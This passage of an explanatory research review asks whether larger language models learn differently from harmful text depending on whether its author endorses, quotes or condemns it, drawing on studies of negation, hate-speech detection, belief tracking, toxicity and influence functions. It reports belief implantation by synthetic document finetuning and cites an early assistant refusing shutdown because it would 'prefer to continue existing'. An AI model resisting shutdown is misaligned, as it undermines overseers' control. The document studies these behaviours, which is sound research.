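# Does a language model's sensitivity to an author's stance grow with its size?

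## What does sensitivity to an author's stance mean, and how could model size change it?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the next token and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ is the context. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's scale is its number of parameters, which ranges from around ten million in small research models to hundreds of billions or more.

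Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and after each batch they adjust the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. In finetuning, they continue training on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers politely. When either stage uses next-token prediction, the training objective has no term for whether a text's author approved of its contents.

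This matters because much of the harm-related text on the web comes from people who are not promoting harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to sort 3 million web pages from three common pretraining sources. "Toxic" pages promote harm, while "topical" pages discuss it in news reports, analysis, criticism or health advice. In Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered scrape of the web, 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% topical. In the other two sources, which are filtered, topical pages outnumbered toxic ones by roughly three to one. C4 was 2.1% toxic and 6.8% topical, and FineWeb was 3.9% toxic and 10.6% topical. Many topical pages are neutral rather than condemning, and some may contain no offensive wording at all. In the hate and violence category, the classifier had the most trouble with pages that merely report someone's hateful statement.

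### One sentence in four frames

An author's stance is their attitude toward the content of a text. The frame is the wording around the content that shows this stance or who is speaking. The sentence below, about an invented town, appears in four frames.

| Frame | Text | Author's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | People from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job, so don't bother interviewing them. | Agreement |
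| Quoted | "People from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job," the manager told the tribunal. | Not shown |
| Reported | The manager believed that people from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job. | Not shown |
| Condemned | It is a lie, and a cruel one, that people from Dunmarsh are too lazy to hold a job. | Rejection |

The same ten words occur in every row. Philosophers of language have long distinguished between using an expression and mentioning it, and this explains part of the difference between the rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example that "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. In the endorsed sentence, the author uses the ten words to insult a town, while in the quoted sentence, the author mentions them to report what a manager said.

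Use and mention are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. Writers often leave out the quotation marks, and in what philosophers call mixed quotation, the same words are both used and mentioned, as in "The manager said that people from Dunmarsh were 'too lazy to hold a job'." Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied the distinction to language models and counted words attributed to somebody else as mention, with or without quotation marks. They paired 1,826 hateful or misleading statements with replies that rebut them. In one pair, a post describes a vaccine as an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeats the phrase to call it inaccurate. On average, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply was 3.44 words.

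Quoting something doesn't establish an author's stance on it. A writer may quote a slur with relish, or reject an idea without repeating a word of it. For a model, recognising quotation marks is therefore only part of recognising attitude, so Gligorić and colleagues treat the strength of the author's stance as a separate factor in the errors they study.

### Reading a text and learning from it

Any of these sentences can appear in a model's prompt, the input that a user supplies, or in its training data. In-context reading means that the model responds to a sentence in its prompt, with its parameters unchanged. Training on the sentence changes the parameters, which may affect what the model writes long afterwards, even when the document is not in the prompt.

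Arguing for a claim in a prompt and finetuning a model on documents that support it can give quite different results. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used both methods to try to make the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 accept false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For the second method, called synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 documents supporting the claim, such as articles and textbook passages, and finetuned the model on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both methods led the model to use the false claim in related tasks. But when a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation, the prompted model often gave it up, while the finetuned model mostly kept it unless it flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

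*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports newer results that support the same conclusion. After two rebuttals, the original model still held to false facts from its prompt in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47 to 55% for finetuned versions. Consistent with this, a readout of the models' internal activity showed that the original model represented the statements as false, while the finetuned versions barely did.

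So a model that reads stance well does not necessarily learn selectively. Even if a model perfectly understands the condemned sentence about Dunmarsh, training on it still makes "lazy" and "job" more probable at the places where they occurred. Good reading can change how far the increase spreads. It might be limited to contexts in which somebody is denouncing a lie, or it might affect everything the model writes about the town. It also matters where the condemnation appears. If the author states the insult first and condemns it only in the next paragraph, a model that predicts from left to right reaches the offensive words before any sign of stance, so its prediction error on those words is the same as in the endorsed version.

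### Small models may lack room for the speaker

Keeping track of authors helps a model predict text. Andreas shows this with a toy encyclopedia written by three groups of authors. One group believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no label identifying the author's group. Given five propositions from an article, a network can predict the sixth much better if it has inferred the author's group.

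Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each. A simple linear classifier could recover the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. Andreas also recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. They found a single unit whose activation predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable.

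If tracking the author improves prediction, a model with spare capacity should learn to do it, but a smaller model may need all its capacity for more common patterns. Small models might therefore learn harmful wording regardless of how the author frames it, while larger ones also take into account who is speaking and with what attitude.

Some evidence for the first half of this comes from work on n-grams, short sequences of neighbouring words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters against counts of sequences of one to five words. During training, every model moved from matching word frequencies to matching longer and longer sequences. The small models ended up nearly as close to the five-word counts as the large ones,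 but they also stayed closer to the counts of shorter sequences, a difference described in the paper as "perhaps due to limited capacity". In all four Dunmarsh frames, the four words before "job" are "lazy to hold a", so a five-word predictor has no access to the stance and would learn the same thing from each.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, add an account of why such an ability could arrive late. They trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each and followed the prediction error on individual tokens as the models grew. The average error falls smoothly with scale. The error on a single token mostly does not: it stays on a plateau and then drops over a fairly narrow range. They describe the drop with the curve

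L(a) ≈ P + Δ[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

where a is the position along the axis of scale (measured as computation per token), P is the error after the drop, Δ the size of the drop, λ its steepness, τ its midpoint, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. Tokens that depend on an author's attitude several sentences back could have a high τ, in which case small models would miss the stance and larger ones would catch it. This is a conjecture, as Wang and colleagues did not sort tokens by stance.

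There are also reasons not to assume that sensitivity to stance grows with model size. The networks in the encyclopedia and review experiments were small by present standards but easily picked up author type and overall tone, so detecting attitude in general doesn't require a large model. Size may matter for subtler cases, such as a friendly article that quotes a cruel remark. Michaelov and colleagues also cite earlier findings that, as models grow, they continue to predict frequent n-grams where these are wrong, and may even do so more.

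### Large models may get more out of every frame

The rival possibility starts from the well-documented finding that a larger model learns more from each example. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that the smallest model needed almost 100 times as much training data as a very large one to reach the same error. Larger models also memorize more readily. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), the larger the model, the fewer times it had to see its training data before it could reproduce 90% of it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), each tenfold increase in parameters went with 19 percentage points more memorized text, and a comparison with similar models trained on other data showed that better guessing alone did not explain the increase. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), the threshold for word-for-word memorization was about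 32 exposures at 3 billion parameters and 16 at 8 billion. According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), the pattern is consistent across studies.

None of these measurements depends on the author's stance. A test for memorized text gives a slur the same score whether it appears in a rant or a court record. If models learn harmful content the same way they learn other content, a larger model should learn more of it whether the author endorses it, quotes it or warns against it.

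Memory alone doesn't establish that, however. A model that has memorized the condemned sentence has memorized "It is a lie" along with the rest. For the possibility to hold, the model must also be able to use the content for other purposes, without the condemnation. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) studies models that answer a search query by producing a web address. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that saw each query–address pair 16 times ranked the right address first for 67.4% of its training pairs, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model that saw each pair twice (64.3%). On queries that neither model had seen, the large model did better, scoring 22.1%, while the small model's score fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16. Repetition improved the small model's recall, but greater size produced something closer to reusable knowledge. Web addresses are very different from hate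 speech or bomb recipes, so whether the advantage carries over to such content needs to be tested.

### Measuring uptake

The two possibilities sound like opposites. Whether they are depends on what one measures, and it helps to write the quantities down. Take a model with N parameters and train three copies of it. The first copy gets no harmful material. The second gets the material in endorsing frames, and the third gets the same material, in the same amount, in condemning frames. Then give all three the same test and let B(N), E(N) and C(N) be the percentages of harmful outputs from the first, second and third copy. Uptake is the rise over B:

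- uptake from endorsed text = E(N) − B(N)
- condemned-text effect = C(N) − B(N)
- stance gap = [E(N) − B(N)] − [C(N) − B(N)] = E(N) − C(N)
- ratio r(N) = [C(N) − B(N)] / [E(N) − B(N)]

The following numbers are invented, to show how the quantities can move.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake from endorsed text | 10 points | 40 points |
| Condemned-text effect | 9 points | 20 points |
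| Stance gap | 1 point | 20 points |
| Ratio of condemned to endorsed uptake | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The large model is far more sensitive to the author's stance than the small one as measured by the stance gap. It is also more sensitive as measured by the ratio r(N), because condemnation removes half of the uptake in the large model and only a tenth in the small one. Yet the condemned text does more than twice as much harm to the large model. The condemned-text effect equals r(N) times the uptake from endorsed text. Between the two models, the uptake from endorsed text grows by a factor of 4 while r(N) shrinks only by a factor of 1.8, so the condemned-text effect grows by a factor of about 2.2. The condemned text would do less harm to the large model than to the small one only if the large model's ratio were below 9/40, or 0.225.

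Larger models may therefore distinguish condemnation from endorsement better and still learn more from condemned text, because they learn more from all text. The gap or ratio between the effects of endorsed and condemned text shows whether models learn from an author's attitude, but a developer deciding whether to leave condemned material in a training set needs to know the effect of the condemned text itself.

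That effect can also be negative. If a model learns from condemnation to reject the content, C(N) drops below B(N), and the model is safer than it would have been without the material. If the condemned-text effect in the invented large model were −5 points, the stance gap would be 45 points. That is more than the whole uptake from endorsed text, so the ratio could no longer be read as a share. Some developers expect condemnation to help and rewrite harmful pages to explain the harm, a practice known as recontextualization, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Others are more wary of condemned text. The instructions for the document filter in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) are to reject any training document in which ChatGPT actually breaks its rules, even when the writer calls the behaviour a failure.

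*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports results for one small model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Enkhbayar finetuned it on insecure code that was either presented as correct or wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Before finetuning, 16.7% of the model's answers to programming requests contained insecure code. This rose to 83.3% after finetuning on code presented as correct and to 76.7% after finetuning on code with warnings. Uptake from endorsed text is therefore about 67 percentage points, the condemned-text effect is 60, the stance gap is about 7, and the ratio of the condemned-text effect to uptake is 0.9. All the rates in the experiment are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per condition. If so, the gap is two answers. Enkhbayar tested no larger model and says that the effect of scale is unknown.

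In the same experiment, another copy, finetuned on deliberately secure code, gave insecure answers 10.0% of the time. Using that copy as the baseline raises both uptakes by about 7 points but doesn't change the stance gap, because B(N) cancels out. With enough training, though, the gap will close however sensitive the model is to the warnings, because E(N) and C(N) will both approach the 100% limit. A model too weak to write a working exploit will also show no gap, because it will show no uptake from either frame. A comparison across sizes would ideally use several amounts of training text, to avoid mistaking the effect of either limit for a change in sensitivity to stance.

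### Knowing, reproducing and endorsing

So far, "harmful output" has meant whatever a test measures, and different tests measure different things. A model may know harmful content, meaning it can recognise it or answer questions about it. It may reproduce the content when a prompt invites it to. Or it may endorse the content, by asserting it in its own voice or acting on it. Training on a condemned text might well increase a model's knowledge of the content while making the model less likely to endorse it.

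*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) aims to teach a 1-billion-parameter model to understand toxic text without reproducing it. The model trains on toxic Reddit posts, but with a different training rule for the toxic words. In one variant, the rule penalises the model for giving the most toxic words a high probability, though it can still use the posts as context.

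Reproducing a claim and endorsing it are harder to tell apart when a model answers a question with a falsehood, because it seems to be asserting it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions for *TruthfulQA* and found that the largest models of the day were generally the least truthful. Andreas points to a follow-up in the same work that complicates reading this as large models believing more falsehoods. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%, and when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. The model's parameters were the same each time. The model had been imitating a typical answer from the web, and it could imitate a better-informed author when the prompt described one.

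Slocum and colleagues offer a stricter test for something like endorsement. They check whether a model applies a claim when the prompt doesn't mention it, and whether it defends the claim when challenged. For example, they ask the model to write control code for a smart oven and look at the temperature it sets for cakes. A model that only repeats the claim should fail both checks.

The choice of outcome can reverse a result. Enkhbayar measured reproduction by counting answers that contained insecure code, and found almost no difference between the frames (a stance gap of 7 points). But every answer from the model trained on examples with warnings also included a warning. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign of rote pattern completion, which may be right. Still, if we count only insecure code offered without a warning, the rate is 83.3% after training on direct examples and zero after training on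 examples with warnings.

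## Do larger models read negation, quotation and attitude better in a prompt?

A warning can change what a model learns from a document only if the model represents the warning internally. Training adjusts the parameters partly according to the model's internal activity at each word. If that activity is nearly the same for "too lazy to hold a job" in the endorsed and the condemned sentence about Dunmarsh, the adjustments for those words will be nearly the same. A model must therefore be able to represent a frame to use it in training, though it may still fail to use it.

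### Word overlap and negation

Early evidence favoured larger models. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) finetuned smaller and larger versions of several models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on pairs that share nearly all their words. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of these pairs. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors."

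After one pass through the training data, the base RoBERTa model (about 125 million parameters) got 9.7% of the misleading pairs right, while the large one (about 355 million) got 81.4%. The two were only 2 points apart on ordinary test questions, so a standard test would have hidden the difference. Longer training closed much of the gap, with the base model reaching 76.8% after six passes. Size mattered much less for recognising paraphrases, where the large model got 23.9% of the misleading pairs right after six passes and the base model got 21.9%. These models are finetuned classifiers, so the results are more about what models learn from labelled examples than how they read a prompt.

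*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on negated questions in three of four model families when they had to answer directly. The study tested 17 models on 100 two-choice questions rewritten to include a negation, such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?" with the options "speed" and "force". The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which range from roughly 350 million parameters (Ada) to 175 billion (Davinci). Guessing would score 50%.

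| | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 44% | 47% | 61% | 76% |
| Negated questions | 54% | 54% | 36% | 33% |
| Negated questions, with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 53% | 65% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline by splitting the task in two. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original questions and s the probability that it treats a negated question differently from the original. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

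a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s) = (1 − s) + a(2s − 1)

When s is below one half, the factor 2s − 1 is negative, so any gain in knowledge lowers the score. A model that ignores "not" gets a negated question wrong exactly when it knows the answer to the original. In the experiments, knowledge (a) rose fairly steadily with model size, while s stayed near zero and then climbed steeply. Depending on where that climb begins, the score can fall, follow a U-shape or rise steadily as models grow.

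This gives a third possibility for harmful text, besides its effect steadily falling or rising with size. Mid-sized models might be the worst affected, if models get better at extracting content before they get better at reading how it is framed. But the GPT-3 results are not firm evidence of this pattern. Accuracy on negated questions did recover in a more heavily trained series of the same models, reaching 71% when they answered directly, but the recovery came with two later versions of Davinci, so it may be due more to training than to size.

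Recent models still have trouble with negation. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Some prompts proposed that he should rob it and others that he should not. The researchers counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed that he should rob the store or disagreed that he should not.

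By this count, endorsement across all the dilemmas rose from 24% to 77% in one group of models when the proposal contained "not". But 77% endorsement here means that the models agreed with "should not" only 23% of the time, about as often as they agreed with "should". They rejected most proposals with either wording, as one would expect if they were ignoring the "not".

The group consisted of four open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% in eight American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% in four Chinese ones. This compares groups of models, not sizes of the same model, and the groups also differ in their developers, their training and how Elkins and Chun ran them. If the comparison is evidence about size at all, it suggests a weakness in small models. Across all 16, models with more parameters tended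 to be less sensitive to wording, but the relationship was weak (r² = 0.25). The percentages also overstate endorsement. Human annotators read a sample of answers and found that 39 of the 102 that the agree-or-disagree count had treated as endorsements were not.

A model that answers a negated prompt wrongly may still represent the negation internally but fail to use it. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, looked for such representations in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They wrote more than 600 pairs of harmful and safe claims that differed only by a negation, and a second set that also included rephrasings, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." They added "Yes" or "No" to each claim and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the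 activity in one layer of the model. They trained it to give opposite scores to the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same claim, without labels for which claims were harmful.

The probe told harmful from safe claims with at least 75% accuracy in only 1.6% of layers in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, compared with 28% of layers in models with 2 billion or more. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the probe's scores became much less consistent in the larger models, so the separation depended on the negation. But all the small models belong to older families such as BERT and GPT-2, while the larger ones are versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, many of them finetuned to follow instructions. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of several years of other improvements.

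### Quotation and swearing

Models seem to misread condemnation that quotes its target more often than plain negation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the errors of three models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences sorted by type. On sentences that quote hate speech to denounce it, the worst category for all three models, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. On sentences that negate a hateful claim, Llama-3 was wrong 37% of the time and Flan-T5 22%.

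Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on longer replies to hateful posts, classifying 8.9% of them as hate speech compared with 11.1%. When they asked more directly whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies. GPT-3.5 made that mistake in only 6.8%, but it missed many more cases of real use, so the overall error rates were close (12.2% for GPT-4 and 13.5% for GPT-3.5). OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, so the comparison can't show an effect of scale.

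The errors varied with surface features such as quotation marks and word choice. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies that contained quotation marks as hateful and 7.2% of those that didn't, although the first figure appears to be two replies out of seven. For replies to misinformation, the corresponding rates were 25.0% and 9.8%. Blunt words such as "lies", "fake" and "misleading" were more common in rebuttals of misinformation that GPT-4 classified correctly, while "please" and "correct" were more common in those that it mistook for misinformation. A model may therefore be more likely to miss a rebuttal when it is polite.

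GPT-4 could tell use from mention when the prompt drew attention to the difference. Gligorić and colleagues added a definition of the two, a few examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of replies that GPT-4 flagged as hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while its detection of real hate speech fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

Swear words can mislead models in the same way as quoted abuse, and there is some evidence that they mislead larger models more. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) appended a swear word to harmless sentences from HateCheck and asked models whether the result was hate speech. Accuracy fell sharply, and fell further in the larger models. If size reduced reliance on surface cues, one would expect accuracy to fall less in those models.

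This result is narrow, though, because the general-purpose models that Ye and colleagues compared had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and only two, Qwen 3 8B and 14B, came from the same family. Larger models did better on other tests in the same study. When Ye and colleagues replaced the swear words in harmless sentences with the tag "profanity", larger models that reasoned before answering improved, while smaller models got worse with or without reasoning. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, was more robust than the general-purpose models both when Ye and colleagues masked swear words and when they added them. Training for moderation may therefore matter more for this skill than a few billion extra parameters.

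### Who believes what

The reported version of the Dunmarsh sentence, in which the manager "believed" that people from the town are lazy, requires a different skill, which is keeping a person's belief separate from the facts. Psychologists test this in children with the false-belief task. John puts a book in a box, and somebody else moves it to a basket, either while John watches or while he is away. The child then has to say where John will look for the book.

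*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 such passages, comparing the probabilities each model gave the two locations as the next word. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (finetuning a model to follow instructions) had a significant effect of its own. The average model scored 56.4%, barely above chance. The best model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

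Models also favoured the original location more when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the", and this effect was stronger in larger models. Trott and colleagues found the same effect in people, which makes some sense because writers often use "thinks" when they doubt the claim that follows. A model that uses such verbs as a shortcut might discount the manager's opinion simply because the sentence contains "believed", and it would then discount a true belief in the same way.

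Size does not help without enough training text. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tests two families of models on the same passages over the course of pretraining. The Pythia models, trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve either. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did, late in the first stage of pretraining.

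Even these two scored below chance in the most informative case, where John had not seen the move and the passage did not mention what he thought. Later finetuning on instructions and human preferences raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score there considerably. Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who had moved the object and so knew where it was. The 13-billion-parameter model's answers still shifted depending on what the other character knew, which suggests it had partly mixed up the two people.

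Probes of models' internal representations suggest more ability than the models' answers do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one research group found that two models with about 7 billion parameters internally represent a character's belief separately from the actual state of affairs. A later study of several model families found that these representations became more reliable with size and with instruction tuning. Models that often fail to use this information may therefore still contain it.

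### Matching the tone of a prompt

Another way to measure sensitivity to attitude is to let the model continue a text. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind tested its Gopher models, with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on about 10,000 sentence openings from the web. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and the Perspective classifier scored them for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion.

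The toxicity of a model's continuation followed that of the prompt more closely as models grew, up to about 7 billion parameters, so toxic prompts drew more toxic text from large models than from small ones. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every size. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic comments after seeing 20 labelled examples. The smallest model did no better than chance, while the largest scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one about 76% of the time.

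This pattern could mean that larger models pick up an author's attitude and continue in character, or that they are better at repeating the kind of vocabulary they have just seen. A further test in *Scaling Language Models* favours the first explanation. DeepMind gave the models a dialogue prompt describing an assistant that was to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive", then had a user ask toxic questions. Toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. The user's words were still in the prompt, but larger models seem to have given more weight to the described speaker. The questions were adapted from the original openings, so the two tests are not perfectly matched.

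Later work confirms the rise in untuned models but finds no clear pattern after safety training. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data, and found that the toxicity of their continuations rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters, then levelled off. Between 7 and 70 billion parameters, toxicity fell slightly and then rose slightly in the safety-tuned Llama 2-Chat models, and did the reverse in Tulu 2, another tuned family.

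Tuning appears to matter more than size here. In models trained only to predict text, the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.65. In models finetuned on human or AI preferences, it was 0.49 overall and only 0.16 for highly toxic prompts. But *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two newer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, had a probability above 98% of responding to toxic prompts with toxic text.

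A direct test of stance would need to present the same abuse in endorsing and condemning frames, which none of these experiments did. It would also need different scoring. Gligorić and colleagues found that Perspective, the classifier used for both the Gopher and the Pythia results, rated 20% of the replies that opposed hate speech as toxic. Perspective could therefore give similar scores to a model that joins in the abuse and one that quotes it to object.

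### From reading to training

A model's failure to read a frame is more useful than a success for predicting what training will do. If Pythia models of every size really can't separate a character's belief from the facts, then any difference in how those sizes learn from reported speech must have another cause. This inference needs care, because a model can represent a distinction without showing it in its answers.

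The successes carry over to training less easily, partly because a prompt can include help that training lacks. Written reasoning raised Davinci's accuracy on negated questions from 33% to 65%, and it was part of the prompt that cut GPT-4's errors on counterspeech. In ordinary next-token training, the model cannot write out reasoning about a document before the algorithm adjusts its parameters, so it has to pick up the frame in a single pass.

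Developers normally test a finished model, but the model saw most of the harmful text in its pretraining data earlier, when it was worse at reading. In the OLMo 2 models, the ability to attribute beliefs appeared late in the first stage of pretraining and improved again in finetuning. Before then, these models learned from reported or condemned statements largely without being able to tell who believed what. A large model that reads stance well today may therefore have learned from much of its harmful material when it read stance no better than a small model does.

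Zhang and colleagues ran a small training experiment. They added a sentence to each of a set of film reviews, saying that the review "does suggest" the film is good or bad, or in a few cases that it "does not suggest" this. They then finetuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on the reviews and asked them to complete both kinds of sentence. Larger models were always better at completing the ordinary sentence. On the negated one, the effect of size depended on how often the training data contained a negation. When 0.01% of the reviews had one, larger models did worse. At 0.1%, performance first fell and then rose with model size, and at 1% larger models did better. Training for three passes instead of one had a similar effect to adding more negated examples.

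So whether size helps a model learn to use "not" can depend on how much practice the training data gives it. But even this experiment measured whether the models learned to handle a negated sentence, not whether they absorbed less of a claim because its author had rejected it. Models that correctly treat a document as false when it is in the prompt can still come to believe its contents after training on it.

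## Do larger models learn from a text's meaning rather than its wording?

The most direct way to find out what a model learned from one text is to train the model twice, once with the text and once without it. Doing this for millions of texts would take far too much compute. Influence functions take less compute, and estimate how a model's output would change if one training text had slightly more weight. Researchers can use them to see whether an answer draws on texts that share its words or texts that share its meaning. They can also see whether warnings about a behaviour make a model more likely to describe itself as behaving that way.

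### How an influence function works

The calculation starts with a query, a prompt and a completion researchers want to explain. The prompt might be "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". The quantity of interest, f, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the completion after the prompt.

The next step is to compute the gradient of f, a list with one number for each parameter, showing how much f would change if that parameter increased slightly. Each training text also has a gradient, which shows how the model's prediction error on that text, L, depends on the parameters. Training on the text moves the parameters against this second gradient to reduce the error. If the same move makes the completion more probable, the text supports the completion.

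Comparing the two gradients directly would be misleading, because some parameters are freer to move than others. Changing a parameter that matters to many other texts would damage the model's predictions on them, and the rest of the training data would pull it back. A matrix G, called the curvature, records how strongly the data resist movement in each direction. The influence function divides by this resistance:

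score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the training text, θ the model's final parameters, ∇ the gradient, I the identity matrix and λ a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The minus sign appears because training reduces L.

In an invented model with two parameters, a small increase in either one raises f equally, so the gradient of f is (1, 1). Training on a text pushes the parameters in the direction (4, 1). Without the curvature term, the score would be 4 + 1 = 5, mostly from the first parameter. If the curvature term gives the first parameter a resistance of 8 and the second a resistance of 1, the score is 4/8 + 1/1 = 1.5, mostly from the second.

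For a model with billions of parameters, G would have billions of rows and columns. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, which splits G into one block per layer. It then builds each block from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the error signals at its outputs. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the block has about M × P rows, while the two matrices have about M and P. Finally, it corrects the estimated resistance in each direction.

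They still needed a gradient for every training text they considered, and computing these for the whole training set would have taken as much compute as pretraining. So they scanned a sample of at least 10 million 512-token passages, comparing every passage with compressed gradients from many queries at once. For some searches they used only 10,000 passages that shared unusual words with the query, which takes less compute but biases the results towards overlap in wording.

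When Grosse and colleagues left out the curvature term, the top text for a query about shutting down an AI was a set of instructions for a craft project. For a query about measuring inflation, 36 of the top 50 texts contained related keywords when they included the curvature term, but only 10 did when they left it out.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries were conversations with an early Anthropic AI assistant. In one, a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

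In the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts for this answer all shared short runs of words with it but little else. One is a news article about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so, according to the writer, "has no right to continue existing". Training on this article is estimated to make the assistant's answer more probable, even though the article denies a right to exist and the assistant asserts a wish to exist. One would expect this of a model that learns wording regardless of the author's attitude.

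The highest-scoring texts for the 52-billion-parameter model share few words with the answer. The top one comes from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another describes a man close to death in a desert.

The parody query shows a similar change. In it, a user claims to have a condition that makes true statements look false and asks for a false answer about who leads Canada. The assistant replies that the prime minister is the pop singer Justin Bieber, who has made the rock group Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". For the smallest model, the top 50 texts all shared keywords with the exchange, such as "Nickelback", but had no deeper connection to it. For the largest model, the top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. One was a spoof in which Scottish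 villages negotiate their own trade deals after Brexit.

Of these examples, parody is the most closely related to stance, because a satirist writes false statements without asserting them. The large model seems to have connected texts whose authors do this, even when their words and subjects differ, so it could learn from a spoof how to write spoofs. The scores don't measure whether the satire also made its false statements more probable in a serious answer.

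Translating the queries separates meaning from wording more cleanly. For each model, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts with the highest influence scores for the shutdown query and the ten with the highest scores for a query about the composition of water. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English texts against the translations. In the smallest model, the texts had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually with model size, and shared words can hardly explain that growth.

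The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small model, though. Its top texts for the shutdown query scored highly because they shared English words with the query, so they were bound to lose influence after translation. Scoring the large model's texts in the small model too would have been a better test.

Grosse and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to describe the six top texts for each of seven queries and to say how each text related to the answer. The workers knew the texts might have influenced a chatbot, which may have encouraged them to look for connections. The table shows how many of the six texts fitted the subject or task, judging by the workers' descriptions.

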